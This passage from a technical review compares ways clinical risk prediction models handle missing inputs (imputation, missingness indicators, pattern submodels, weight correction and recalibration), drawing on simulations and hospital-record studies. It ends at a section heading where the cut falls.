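Complete-case analysis pairs with submodels because the submodel for a patient with nothing missing is the complete-case model. Both do well when missingness depends only on the inputs, since excluding patients based on their inputs doesn't change the risk for any given set of inputs. Multiple imputation fails when missingness depends on the missing value itself, because it fills in values using measured patients, whose values in this simulation were higher than those of unmeasured patients.

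Patients with complete data give a misleading estimate of risk when missingness depends on the outcome. In the simulation, the odds of having the input measured were about 1.65 times as high for patients who had the outcome. If half of all patients lack the measurement, and ignoring the other input, a group with a true risk of 20% has a risk of about 24% among measured patients. A model fitted to complete cases would predict this 24%, which is too high once staff measure everyone.

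Catoire and colleagues prove that complete case analysis gives the right missingness-conditional probability for patients with complete data, whatever the reason for the missing values. This is the probability for patients whom staff chose to measure, and for them 24% is correct. The result above does not contradict this, because Tsvetanova and colleagues assume that staff will start measuring everyone, which is itself a missingness shift. A developer who plans to "require complete data" therefore has to decide whether staff will measure the missing inputs or the software will not run without them.

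### When gaps remain at deployment

The results are simpler if the deployed software will fill in missing values. A model deployed with mean imputation stayed calibrated only if it was also developed with mean imputation, and the same held for regression imputation and for multiple imputation without the outcome. Pattern submodels have to be developed as such anyway. Validation gave an unbiased estimate of performance when it used the same method as deployment. A few other combinations gave only a small bias. For example, a model deployed with regression imputation could be validated using multiple imputation that included the outcome, provided values were missing by chance or because of the other input.

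The simulated population shows why a mismatch does harm. When the two inputs are strongly correlated (0.75), the true model is roughly

score = −1.6 + 0.5 × X₁ + 0.5 × X₂

with both inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages. A patient has a high X₂ of 2 and no X₁, and the gap is due to chance. People with an X₂ of 2 have an average X₁ of 1.5, so the correct risk is 54%, and regression imputation gives 54%. Mean imputation fills in zero and gives 35%. For a patient with an X₂ of −2, mean imputation errs the other way, giving 7% when the correct risk is 4%. It pulls everyone without an X₁ toward the middle, because it ignores what X₂ reveals about X₁.

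Suppose the developers instead fit the model to mean-filled data, with half the X₁ values missing. Some of the weight moves from X₁ to X₂. By a rough calculation, the weights become 0.3 and 0.76, and the patient with an X₂ of 2 and no X₁ gets 48%, much closer to the correct 54%. But a patient with the same X₂ and a measured X₁ of zero also gets 48%, when the correct risk is 35%. Handling missing values the same way in development and deployment makes the model well calibrated on average across all patients, but its predictions are still too low for patients like the first and too high for patients like the second.

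Compatibility doesn't show which way of deploying a model is best, since mean imputation at every stage and submodels at every stage are both compatible. Tsvetanova and colleagues also acknowledge that validation bias is zero by definition when validation and deployment use the same method, so the simulation could not have found any in the matched combinations. It did show how consistently validation is biased when the methods don't match, including in the common practice of validating with multiple imputation and then deploying with averages. QRISK has a related mismatch, because its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the deployed tool fills in averages or the most common category. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a tool would ideally have two models, one for patients with complete data and one for patients with missing data.

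Validation bias depended mainly on how the researchers handled missing values at validation, and much less on how they had developed the model. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore fill in missing values the way its own software will, even if the original developers used another method. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, add that the test should use the stored imputation equations rather than refit them to the test patients, because the software will handle new patients one at a time and can't refit the equations. Refitting makes more sense for a model that will require complete data, because imputation at validation then only replaces measurements that staff will take in practice.

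### One draw or the average of many

The studies disagree about whether developers should use the outcome in multiple imputation when the deployed software will also impute missing values. Sisk and colleagues found it better to leave the outcome out at development, as did Tsvetanova and colleagues. But Muller and colleagues found that, when values were missing by chance, multiple imputation came close to the correct probabilities only if developers had included the outcome in the imputation, even though it was unavailable at prediction.

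The likely explanation is how the researchers scored the predictions. For the patient with an X₂ of 2, two typical draws of X₁ are 0.84 and 2.16, for which the true model predicts risks of 46% and 62%. Muller and colleagues averaged the predictions for each patient, which gives the correct 54%. Sisk and colleagues measured performance separately in each imputed dataset and averaged the results. This makes the predictions look too extreme, because patients who happened to get 62% have the outcome no more often than those who got 46%. Leaving the outcome out of the imputation at development shrinks the weight on X₁, which makes the separate predictions less extreme and improves their score.

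A doctor would normally see one averaged probability. The advice to leave the outcome out probably doesn't apply to software that works this way. The theorem by Josse and colleagues also supports using the outcome at development and then averaging over draws.

### Which methods reach which target

Comparing each deployment strategy with the best possible prediction helps in choosing between them. Catoire and colleagues made this comparison for the two targets they define, the probability given the recorded values (missingness-unconditional) and the probability given both those values and which values are missing (missingness-conditional).

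The study simulated two continuous inputs, one of them sometimes missing, and a continuous outcome. It covered five reasons for the missing values, and for each it raised the expected share missing from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. At every step it generated 1,000 patients for fitting the models and 1,000 for testing them, and measured the average squared error.

For each method, the table shows the target whose lowest possible error the method came close to. "Averaging" means modelling the distribution of the missing input and averaging the predictions over it.

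| Why the input is missing | Submodels; imputation or averaging with indicators | Imputation or averaging without indicators | Complete-case submodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Both (they coincide) | Both | Both |
| The other input | Both (they coincide) | Both | Both |
| The missing value | Conditional | Neither | Unconditional |
| The missing value and the outcome | Conditional | Neither | Neither |
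| The outcome, not the missing value | Conditional | Unconditional | Neither |

As the theory predicts, the conditional target had lower error than the unconditional target whenever the two differed. Methods that use the missingness pattern reached the conditional target in every case, including when values were missing not at random. Imputation without indicators reached the unconditional target when missingness depended on the outcome but not on the missing value, which confirms the weaker condition described in the theory section.

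When missingness depended on the missing value itself, imputation without indicators still came close to the unconditional target for patients with missing data, but unexpectedly missed it for patients with complete data. The distorted imputations had changed the model's weights, which affected every patient's prediction. Complete-case submodels missed both targets in the last two rows because their predictions were close to the conditional probability for patients with complete data and to the unconditional probability for the rest.

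These results favour submodels and indicators, but the simulated conditions were easy. Only one input had missing values, so there were only two missingness patterns, each with hundreds of patients in most runs. The relationships and the fitted models were both linear, and values were missing for the same reason in the development and test data.

### Indicators when testing habits change

Sisk and colleagues tested indicators more broadly, in 864 configurations with 200 repetitions each. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, and one of the two inputs was missing up to 75% of its values. Indicators improved performance in some cases, and regression imputation and indicators could slightly outperform multiple imputation when values were still missing at deployment. Efthimiou and colleagues, summarising this work, say that single imputation can perform well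 but that multiple imputation tends to be more consistent and stable.

Sisk and colleagues also found that indicators did harm when missingness depended on the outcome, whereas Catoire and colleagues found that they worked well in that situation. Indicators can do harm, for example, when values that were missing during development are always recorded at deployment. In the earlier example, a model with an indicator learns that measured patients have a 24% risk and unmeasured ones a lower risk. If staff then measure everyone, the indicator is always zero and the model predicts a 24% risk for the whole group instead of 20%.

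*Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) shows how large such errors can get. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients whose risk depended on two factors, only one of which could appear in the record. That factor was missing for about half of the patients, mostly those at low risk, as when a general practitioner sees no need to check a healthy patient's cholesterol. He fitted models to these patients and applied the models to 20,000 new patients under four testing habits. The table compares two ways of handling the missing values. The first fills in zero and adds an indicator that the value was missing. The second imputes the value by a random draw that used the outcome. Groenwold calls the second method multiple imputation, but he made only one draw. The average error is in percentage points, and a positive number means the predicted risk was too high.

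| Testing habits at deployment | Indicator: average error | Indicator: AUC | Imputation: average error | Imputation: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at development | −0.4 | 0.699 | −0.5 | 0.622 |
| Everyone measured | +10.4 | 0.663 | −4.2 | 0.663 |
| A random half measured | −2.4 | 0.541 | −4.3 | 0.663 |
| Nobody measured | −15.1 | 0.500 | not possible | not possible |

While measurement habits stay the same, the indicator model ranks patients better than a model with complete data does (an AUC of 0.663), because whether a value is missing is also related to the factor that is never recorded. When a random half of patients are measured, the indicator model's predictions are about 10 points too high for measured patients and 15 points too low for the others. These errors largely cancel, so the average error is only 2.4 points, but the model ranks patients little better than chance.

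Groenwold's results also show why developers should supply the average from the development data with the model. When a model includes a missingness indicator, filling in zero and filling in the average should give identical predictions, and they do when measurement habits stay the same. When a random half of the new patients are measured, the calibration error is almost twice as large with the average as with zero. This is probably because the average was calculated from the new patients, among whom the measured ones were no longer mostly high-risk.

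Whether a model changes testing habits may depend on how it is presented to doctors. Groenwold argues that if it runs inside the record system and only flags high-risk patients, doctors may remain unaware of its inputs and test as before. A printed score chart lists the inputs, and doctors who see cholesterol on it may measure it more often. Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020), in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, urge caution about using missingness indicators for prediction. Catoire and colleagues cite them when warning that a missingness shift can cancel out all the benefit of using the missingness pattern.

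Groenwold warns against using his example to rank methods, because it relies on one artificial population with a strong link between patients' risk and whether they were tested. With a weaker link, missing indicators would improve predictions less while testing habits stayed the same, and would harm them less when those habits changed.

### Repeated visits

Indicators may matter less in records that follow patients over time. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) simulated 250 older adults with five yearly visits each and predicted whether they had fallen since the last visit. Walking speed, balance and two kinds of medication were sometimes missing, with about 20% or 50% of data missing overall. Across 250 simulated datasets, the AUC stayed near 0.75 with or without indicators, even when the simulation made falls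 depend directly on which values were missing.

This is weak evidence that indicators are unnecessary. The model estimated each patient's baseline risk from that patient's own falls, which leaves less for an indicator to explain. A new patient has no such history. Ehrig and colleagues also used the outcome to impute the inputs, which isn't possible when predicting for a new patient, and they didn't measure calibration, where Groenwold's models had their largest errors. The imputed medication values were wrong 46% to 63% of the time, about as bad as guessing. The study suggests that adding four indicators to a model of this size did not worsen its ranking of patients.

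### More inputs and fewer patients

Tsvetanova and colleagues used 100,000 patients and one incomplete input, so none of their methods ran short of data. Muller and colleagues tested five inputs, each missing a quarter of the time, with between 500 and 50,000 patients for development. Five inputs produce 31 patterns of available data, not counting patients with nothing recorded. For any given input, about 40 of 500 patients would lack that input alone, and one or two would have that input alone, which is too few patients to fit a useful submodel.

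In these small samples, mean imputation was a good baseline, and adding indicators made it slightly worse when values were missing by chance. Submodels needed large samples, but they were the only method whose errors seemed to be approaching zero when each missingness pattern had its own averages and spreads, a case of values missing not at random. With 50,000 patients, mean imputation with indicators misclassified about 2 percentage points more patients than submodels did. The difference was 5 points in two of the patterns, so a method that does well on average can still predict poorly for patients who lack particular tests.

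Most of these simulations also generate outcomes with the same kind of formula that the researchers then fit, which makes every method look better than it should. When Muller and colleagues simulated inputs with curved relationships to each other, no method matched the correct probabilities. Multiple imputation based on random forests, which combine many decision trees and can follow such curves, came closest but took much longer to train.

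Martin and colleagues asked how many patients developers need when some data are missing. They simulated ten inputs, any of which could be missing, in 240 scenarios. The standard formula, which assumes complete data, gave a minimum of 897 patients for an average calibration slope of 0.9. That was just enough with complete data, but with missing data the average slope fell below 0.9, and it fell further when data were still missing at deployment.

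The average slope is also a poor guide to the result from a developer's single dataset. With 897 complete records, only 53% of the simulated datasets produced a model with a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. When 40% to 60% of patients had a missing value, fewer than 40% of the datasets did. With 60% of patients affected, models built with multiple imputation needed twice as many patients to be as dependable as models built on complete data. The lasso, a fitting method that shrinks the weights to prevent overfitting, corrected the average slope, but results still varied about as much between datasets.

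As a rough guide, Martin and colleagues suggest dividing the standard sample size by 1 − π, where π is the proportion of missing data. If 40% is missing, a sample size of 897 becomes 1,495. They prefer to simulate the planned study, including its missing data, and tried this for a model of death in intensive care with 22% of data missing. The standard formula gave a sample size of 2,836 patients, but at that size fewer than 45% of the simulated models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. With 4,254 patients, 56% did with complete case analysis and up to 73% with imputation. If a team can't get enough patients for the method it plans to deploy, Martin and colleagues advise waiting for more data or using fewer inputs rather than switching to a method that needs fewer patients.

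## Tests on hospital records: imputation, submodels and retraining

With real records, researchers don't know each patient's correct probability and usually don't know why a value is missing. They can only compare predictions with what later happened to the patients. This comparison shows which method predicts better in a particular dataset, but it seldom separates missing-input bias from other causes of error. Two of the simulation studies described above also included a comparison of this kind on real records.

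### Deaths after lung surgery

Tsvetanova and colleagues used a surgical registry of 6,600 patients who had part of a lung removed in Manchester or Liverpool between 2012 and 2018. Of these, 204 (3.1%) died within 90 days. The researchers predicted these deaths from 12 inputs, including age, body mass index and the extent of the operation. Results from a test of how well the lungs transfer gas were missing for 18% of patients, and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and body mass index were each missing for about 9%.

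The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement and the same size as the original. They developed models on each sample with every method from their simulation, then applied them to the original 6,600 patients. As in the simulation, performance estimates were generally most accurate when validation handled missing values the same way the deployed software would. If the software would use submodels, validating with any other method gave a large error in the estimate. Regression imputation and multiple imputation were more interchangeable than in the simulation, since validating with either gave a good estimate for software that used the other.

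This was a mild test. The gas transfer result was missing for 19.6% of the patients who died and 18.3% of those who survived, so its absence was almost unrelated to the outcome. The registry had also removed every variable with more than 20% of values missing before the researchers received the data. Each model was also tested partly on patients used to fit it, because a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original patients. This inflates the measured performance of all the models, probably most for submodels, because they have the most weights to fit. It matters less for the study's main aim, which was to compare ways of validating the same model.

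### Severe injuries in Bordeaux

Missing values were much more informative among the 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux. About 40% of the patients without a pulse oximetry reading had a severe injury, compared with 18% of those with one. Catoire and colleagues predicted severe injury from age, altered mental status, clotting disorders and low blood oxygen. They predicted each patient's risk with a model fitted to the other 677, and measured the Brier score (lower is better). The second-to-last row combines four rare patterns.

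| Missing inputs | Patients | Submodels | Multiple imputation | Multiple imputation with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Blood oxygen | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clotting disorder | 78 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.345 |
| Mental status | 45 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.340 |
| Two or three of these | 38 | 0.283 | 0.213 | 0.298 |
| All patients | 678 | 0.165 | 0.228 | 0.299 |

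Submodels have the best overall score, but the comparison is hard to trust. In this dataset, 21.7% of patients had a severe injury, and predicting that risk for every patient would score 0.170, which is better than either version of multiple imputation and only slightly worse than the submodels. Multiple imputation with indicators did even worse than predicting a 50% risk for every patient, which would score 0.25.

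Catoire and colleagues suggest that the version with indicators did badly because it lacked interaction terms, which would let an input's weight depend on what else is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because a logistic regression without interactions can still predict the average risk for everyone and shouldn't do much worse than that. The imputation models also did badly for the 424 patients with no missing inputs. The researchers may have made a mistake in combining the imputed models or converting their scores to probabilities.

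The results for rare patterns are more convincing. Submodels did better than multiple imputation in the three patterns with at least 78 patients and worse in all five patterns with 45 or fewer. Multiple imputation was itself performing poorly, so doing worse than it shows how unreliable a model fitted to a few dozen patients can be. Such small groups are common. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), which uses health records to score the long-term strain on patients' bodies, found 16 patterns with between 1 and 243 patients each.

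### Submodels that share weights

One remedy is to let the submodels learn from each other. Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, give every pattern the same main weights θ and allow each pattern m its own adjustments Δ:

prediction for pattern m = constant for m + sum over the inputs present of (θ + Δ for that input) × value

The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the adjustments, so most of them are exactly zero. The penalty is heavier for patterns with fewer patients, so a rare pattern keeps the main weights unless its data strongly support different ones. With a very large penalty, the method becomes a single model that fills missing values with zero, apart from the separate constants. With no penalty, each pattern gets its own independent weights.

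An adjustment is useful when a missing input overlaps with one that is present. Suppose lactate has a weight of 0.5 and rises by 0.02 for each extra heartbeat per minute. When lactate is missing, the weight on heart rate should increase by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, because heart rate now has to stand in for lactate as well. The general formula is

Δ = Σ_oo⁻¹ Σ_om θ_mis

where Σ_oo holds the covariances among the inputs that are present, Σ_om holds their covariances with the missing ones, and θ_mis holds the weights of the missing inputs. If an input is unrelated to everything that is missing, its weight can stay the same.

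This formula doesn't hold for every reason that values might be missing, although Stempfle and colleagues present it as correct whatever the reason, provided the inputs are normally distributed and the outcome is linear. If staff skip the lactate test whenever the result would be low, lactate rises less steeply with heart rate among untested patients than among patients in general, so the adjustment should be smaller than the formula gives. The method can partly compensate because it learns the adjustments from patients' outcomes instead of calculating them from the formula.

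The researchers tested the method on two medical datasets. In ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease, the task was to predict participants' scores on a cognitive test two years later. In SUPPORT, which covers seriously ill adults in hospital, the task was to predict a score that summarises their physiology. The table gives R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains) and the number of weights each model used.

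| | One linear model with simple filling | Separate submodels | Shared submodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI: R² | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| ADNI: weights | 37 | 430 | 58 |
| SUPPORT: R² | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SUPPORT: weights | 11 | 188 | 102 |

On ADNI, splitting the patients into separate groups made predictions much worse, and sharing weights between the groups undid the damage. Filling in the average and fitting one model worked just as well as sharing weights. On SUPPORT, both kinds of submodel did much better than the single linear model. To imitate informative missingness, the researchers had added 25 points to the physiology score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement. The linear model had no missing indicator, and a single one could have captured that fixed increase. A small neural network with no information about missingness beyond the filled-in averages also reached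 0.56.

The adjustments are easy to inspect. Some ADNI participants had no measurements of three proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease. For them, the weight on a brain scan of glucose use changed from −0.039 to −0.129, so the model relied more on the scan to compensate for the missing proteins. The weight on age fell from 0.121 to almost zero, which is harder to explain and may be noise.

### Correcting the weights without outcomes

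A hospital that uses a model developed elsewhere often has only the published weights. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* with STRATIFY, a 13-input model that identifies patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home from the emergency department. More than 30% of these patients lacked at least one input when the doctor had to decide. Hospital IT teams told the researchers that even a simple chain of imputation equations would be very hard to build into their record systems, but looking up a different set of weights for each missingness pattern was feasible.

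Their method needs the original weights and a group of local patients with every input recorded. It doesn't need those patients' outcomes. For each patient in the group, the software calculates s, the amount that the inputs to be dropped contribute to the score. It then runs an ordinary linear regression of s on the remaining inputs and adds the resulting coefficients to the original weights:

new weights = original weights + (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ s

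W is the table of the remaining inputs, with a column of ones for the constant. In the invented lactate model, suppose lactate averages 1.8 in younger patients and 2.2 in patients over 70. With its weight of 0.5, it then contributes 0.9 to the average younger patient's score and 1.1 to the average older patient's. The regression therefore adds 0.9 to the constant of −3 and 0.2 to the age weight of 1, and the submodel is

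score = −2.1 + 1.2 (if the patient is over 70)

A 75-year-old without a lactate result gets a score of −0.9, or a 29% risk. Filling in a lactate of 2.2 and using the original model gives exactly the same answer. This holds in general because the correction equals the slopes of a linear imputation equation multiplied by the weights of the missing inputs. The correction is also the same as the one in Stempfle and colleagues' formula, but it is calculated from the inputs instead of learned from outcomes.

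The method is therefore a convenient form of regression imputation, with the same errors. In the theory section's selective clinic, where the test is the only input, it amounts to filling in the tested patients' average, so it would give an untested patient a risk of 26.9% when the correct risk is 11.6%. As Sun and colleagues note, the algebra in their derivation requires no assumptions about missingness, but the resulting probabilities are correct only if patients with missing inputs resemble those with complete inputs.

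An older method, the one-step sweep, needs no data from local patients. It uses the original model's covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are correlated, but developers seldom publish it. Sun and colleagues compared the methods in simulations based on STRATIFY, including some in which the local patients differed from those used for development. Their own method performed about as well as imputation, as the algebra would suggest, while the one-step sweep was less reliable when the two populations differed in certain ways.

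According to *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels in prediction* (2026), sweeping makes it easy to derive a submodel for a previously unseen pattern, and the main difficulty is getting a credible full model to start from. The paper suggests combining models fitted to multiply imputed data, because a model fitted only to complete records will often be suspect.

### Elaborate imputation against the average

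If linear imputation equations are too crude, developers can use a more flexible method. In *missForestPredict*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted a popular imputation method to handle one new patient at a time. The software first fills every gap with the average or the most common category. It then trains a random forest to predict each input from all the others, replaces the filled-in values with the forest's predictions, and repeats this until the estimated error stops falling. It saves every forest and runs a new patient's record through the same sequence.

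The researchers compared this kind of imputation with eight others on four large medical datasets in which some values were actually missing. One dataset covers 20,207 trauma patients and another 19,410 stroke patients, both from clinical trials. The other two cover hospital readmissions of people with diabetes and tests for COVID-19. The researchers repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of each dataset into development and test patients, with four types of prediction model.

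Filling in averages was among the best methods in most comparisons. For the stroke patients, the choice of imputation changed the Brier skill score by 0.001 or less in three of the four types of model. (This score is the proportion by which a model's Brier score improves on predicting the average risk for everyone.) In the fourth, a logistic regression with shrunken weights, linear imputation scored 0.125 and filling in averages scored 0.103. For the trauma patients, filling in averages was one of the two best methods for models built from decision trees, and the choice of method made little difference in the regression models.

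The researchers' simulations suggest two reasons why filling in averages does well despite being so crude. One is that predicting a missing input may help little. When the simulated inputs were only weakly correlated, no method clearly did better than averages. Averages did worse when the inputs were strongly correlated and missingness was unrelated to the outcome. In one such case, the skill score was 0.117 with averages and 0.137 with Albu and colleagues' forests.

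The other reason is that a filled-in average can act as a code for "missing", as in Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem. When missingness depended on the outcome and the inputs were strongly correlated, a random forest with averages filled in scored 0.188, while another random forest scored only 0.148 on the complete data, before the researchers removed any values. Better imputation can hide which values were missing by making filled-in values look like real ones. But knowing which values were missing helps only while the reasons for missing values stay the same.

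The forests are fast. For the trauma patients, Albu and colleagues' software took 18 seconds to train the imputation models and about one second to fill in some 6,700 test records. The standard software for multiple imputation took nearly three and a half hours to train, while linear imputation took two seconds.

### Models that avoid missing inputs

Developers can also train a model so that it seldom needs values that are likely to be missing. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction with Missing Values at Test Time* (Stempfle, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One, MINTY, builds a risk score from rules that apply if any one of several conditions is true. In an example for predicting cognitive decline, a patient's score falls by 5.2 points if either of two protein measurements is low. If one is known to be low, the other isn't needed, but if the recorded one is high, the rule still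 depends on the missing value.

MINTY's training procedure penalises rules in proportion to how often they depend on missing values. On the ADNI data, a small penalty reduced the average reliance on missing values from 0.40 to 0.28, while R² fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. The penalised model dropped a rule based on a brain scan of glucose use and another that included a protein measurement, and used hippocampus size and a gene variant instead.

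The second approach applies the same idea to other kinds of model. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) counts a decision tree as relying on a missing value when one of the splits on the patient's path uses it. Training then minimises

average prediction error + α × share of patients for whom the model relies on a missing value

Trees are well suited to avoiding missing inputs because they can use an input for some patients and not for others. If a ward nearly always records lactate in patients with a fast heart rate, the tree can split on heart rate first and use lactate only for those patients. A linear model has to drop lactate for everyone to avoid relying on it.

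Across six datasets, trees and random forests trained this way had AUCs similar to those of ordinary ones but relied far less on missing values. Stempfle gives an example in which the task was to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the median. An ordinary tree had an AUC of 0.90 and relied on a missing value for 18% of countries. A moderate α reduced that to 12% without lowering the AUC. A very large α reduced it to zero, but the tree could then split only on whether the country was in Africa, and its AUC fell to 0.67.

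A model that avoids missing values doesn't need a good substitute for them, but it may lose information about patients who have the measurement. In the selective clinic, a model that never used the test would give everyone a 25.3% risk, including patients with a positive result, whose risk is 73.1%. Models that avoid missing values also make no direct use of the fact that a value is missing. Stempfle acknowledges that models with missing indicators can do better when doctors order a test only for patients they are worried about. A tree that relies on a ward's testing protocol will also encounter missing values if the protocol changes.

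### Training with inputs hidden

The masking experiments showed that a neural network handles hidden inputs better if some inputs were hidden during its training. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to cancer genetics, where hospitals test for different sets of genes. Its model is a transformer that treats each gene as a separate token and ignores the tokens of untested genes. Each time the model trains on a patient, it hides a new random selection of up to half of that patient's genes.

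In the hardest test, on lung cancer, the researchers trained the model on 470 patients with data on 197 genetic features, then applied it to 102 patients at a US centre that recorded only 22 of those features. They used the C-index, which is similar to the AUC but measures how well a model ranks patients by survival time, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. SHIFT scored 0.570, as did a Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, when the 175 missing features were filled with averages.

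SHIFT and the Cox model tied when each combined five versions trained on different parts of the data, but individually the SHIFT versions averaged 0.537 and the Cox versions 0.545. With only 102 patients, a C-index of 0.57 is also hard to distinguish from chance. The choice of imputation mattered more for the conventional models. Filling in missing features from the five most similar patients, instead of with averages, lowered the Cox model's score to 0.496 and a random forest's from 0.553 to 0.437.

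Hiding genes during training may also improve predictions for patients with no missing data. For a type of brain tumour where every hospital had the same 36 features, hiding genes raised SHIFT's C-index from 0.548 to 0.583 in one outside group and from 0.501 to 0.567 in another. For patients held out from the training hospitals, the average C-index fell slightly, from 0.549 to 0.533. Yavuz and colleagues suggest that hiding genes stops the model from depending too heavily on any fixed set of them.

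Adding the 102 US lung cancer patients to the training data raised the C-index in a third group from 0.602 to 0.629. If that improvement is real, a hospital with very incomplete records can still provide useful training data, and developers don't have to limit a model to the inputs that all hospitals share.

Random hiding suits this problem fairly well, because whether a gene is missing depends on the hospital's equipment, not the patient's tumour. It would be less suitable for lactate, since it teaches the model that a value's absence carries no information. The researchers also note that real gaps follow fixed patterns at each hospital, whereas theirs were random. They didn't measure calibration or test models that combine genes with scans or text, where an entire source of data can be absent.

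### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much a hospital must know about its patients and whether it can keep its existing model. The last column covers patients with no missing inputs.

| Method | Patient data needed | Original model | Computation | Effect when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in averages and refit | Records with outcomes | Replaced | Negligible | Weights shift to compensate for the filled values |
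| Impute with forests and refit | Records with outcomes | Replaced | Seconds to a minute | Similar, but usually smaller |
| Separate submodels | Enough outcomes for every pattern | Replaced | Small | The model learns only from complete records |
| Shared submodels | Records with outcomes | Replaced | Small | Little loss, if most weights are shared |
| Avoid missing inputs | Records with outcomes | Replaced | Moderate | Useful measurements may go unused |
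| Hide inputs during training | Many records with outcomes | Retrained | Neural network training | Mixed, with some gains at other hospitals |
| Correct the weights | Complete inputs, no outcomes | Kept, but its weights must be known | Negligible | None |

Only the last method leaves predictions for complete records unchanged, which matters if a regulator or hospital committee has approved the original model. It is also the only one a hospital can apply before following up any of its own patients. But it can't correct for untested patients having a lower or higher risk than their other inputs suggest, because detecting that difference requires outcome data.

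None of the other methods was clearly best overall in these tests. Filling in missing values with a simple method and then refitting the model did as well as shared submodels on ADNI, forests on most of the hospital datasets, and SHIFT on the US lung cancer patients. It is a sensible starting point for a team that can refit its model. But these comparisons mostly measured ranking or average error across all patients, which can hide a large error for patients who lack one particular test.

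### Choosing a method on held-out records

Developers usually choose between methods by testing them on patients held out from development. Most of the studies above did this with patients from the same dataset, although SHIFT was tested at other hospitals. Held-out patients from the same dataset have missing values for the same reasons as the patients used for development. A model can therefore score better in these tests by using the missingness pattern, and the tests don't measure how it will perform if the pattern changes.

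Suppose the developers in the selective clinic are choosing between two models that make the same predictions for tested patients. For an untested patient, the first predicts the conditional probability of 11.6% and the second predicts the unconditional probability of 25.3%. On past records, the first model's Brier score is better by about 0.019 for each untested patient, or 0.009 averaged over the whole clinic. If the analyser breaks and nobody gets tested, the first model's score is worse by 0.019 for every patient. Groenwold's simulation showed the same kind of reversal when testing habits changed. Checking the models on more held-out records of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in the first model.

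Developers can check for one version of this problem with existing records. They can delete the test result from every held-out record and compare the predictions with the outcomes for all held-out patients. This simulates a broken analyser, and in the clinic it would reveal the first model's flaw. Developers can't use old records to check the opposite case, in which a hospital starts to test everyone, because those records contain no results for untested patients.

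## Tests on hospital records: recalibrating by missing input and deciding what to measure

A hospital may have to keep its current model because it can't refit the model or because a committee has approved it. It can still correct predictions for patients with missing inputs if it knows the outcomes of past patients who lacked the same inputs. The software runs the original model with its usual fill-in rule, then adjusts the logit by an amount that depends on which inputs are missing. This recalibration is fitted to patients' outcomes, unlike MCal, which is fitted to the model's own predictions on complete records.

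### A correction for each pattern

In the selective clinic, staff test only the half of their patients who look ill. The model is logit = −3 + 4T, and software that fills in zero gives all 500 untested patients a logit of −3, or 4.7%. In fact 58 of them (11.6%) have the disease. To find the correction, the clinic fits a logistic regression to the untested patients' outcomes. The model's logit enters as an offset, an input whose weight stays fixed at 1, so only the constant can vary. The best constant is 0.97:

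−3 + 0.97 = −2.03, which is a probability of 11.6%

Sisk and colleagues measure a model's error with the same constant, called the calibration intercept. Its target value is 0. The intercept is already 0 for tested patients in the clinic, so their predictions can stay as they are.

The clinic could instead fit one constant for all patients. Adding 0.40 to every logit corrects the total number of predicted cases, but the prediction for untested patients is still too low at 6.9%, and the prediction for patients with a positive test is 80% when it should be 73%.

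A single constant works better when the error is about the same for everyone. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* describes a tool, OxMIV, that predicted 18% as many violent outcomes as occurred in a new group of patients. The outcome was defined differently in that group, and 11% of patients had it, compared with 1% in the development data. Changing the constant made the predicted total match the observed one and improved the Brier score from 0.11 to 0.09. Discrimination stayed the same, as it does whenever every logit moves by the same amount. Separate constants for each pattern of missing inputs change the ranking. In the clinic, they correctly move untested patients above those who tested negative.

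Adding one constant per pattern of missing inputs is enough only if all patients with that pattern need the same correction. In the theory section's example with a varying score, patients with zero-filled logits of −6, −3 and 0 have correct risks of 4%, 25% and 64%. Adding 1.91 to each logit gives 2%, 25% and 87%, while multiplying it by 0.64 and then adding 0.68 gives 4%, 22% and 66%. The second correction uses the Platt formula az + b, which medical statisticians call logistic recalibration. According to *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, logistic recalibration generally worked better than changing the constant alone for a model in use at a large New York health system.

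### When the analyser breaks

Suppose the clinic has added its constant of 0.97, and then the analyser fails, so staff can't test anyone. Now 25.3% of the untested patients have the disease, but the corrected model still predicts a risk of 11.6% for each of them. The right constant for that week is 1.92. A constant fitted to old records doesn't adjust to a missingness shift like this one. *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) also describes this problem.

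A hospital that noticed the error might recalibrate on that week's outcomes. Once the analyser was working again, the model would give every untested patient 25.3%, and staff would scan them all. *Against reflexive recalibration* uses the term "reflexive recalibration" for any adjustment to a miscalibrated model made without considering the cause. Its examples include studies of the Framingham heart disease model, in which researchers replaced the average risk factors and the incidence with those of a new population without discussing why the predictions had been wrong. At the hospital, knowing the cause would suggest using two constants, 0.97 for tests that nobody ordered and 1.92 for results lost to a breakdown, if the records show which is which.

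### Patterns with few patients

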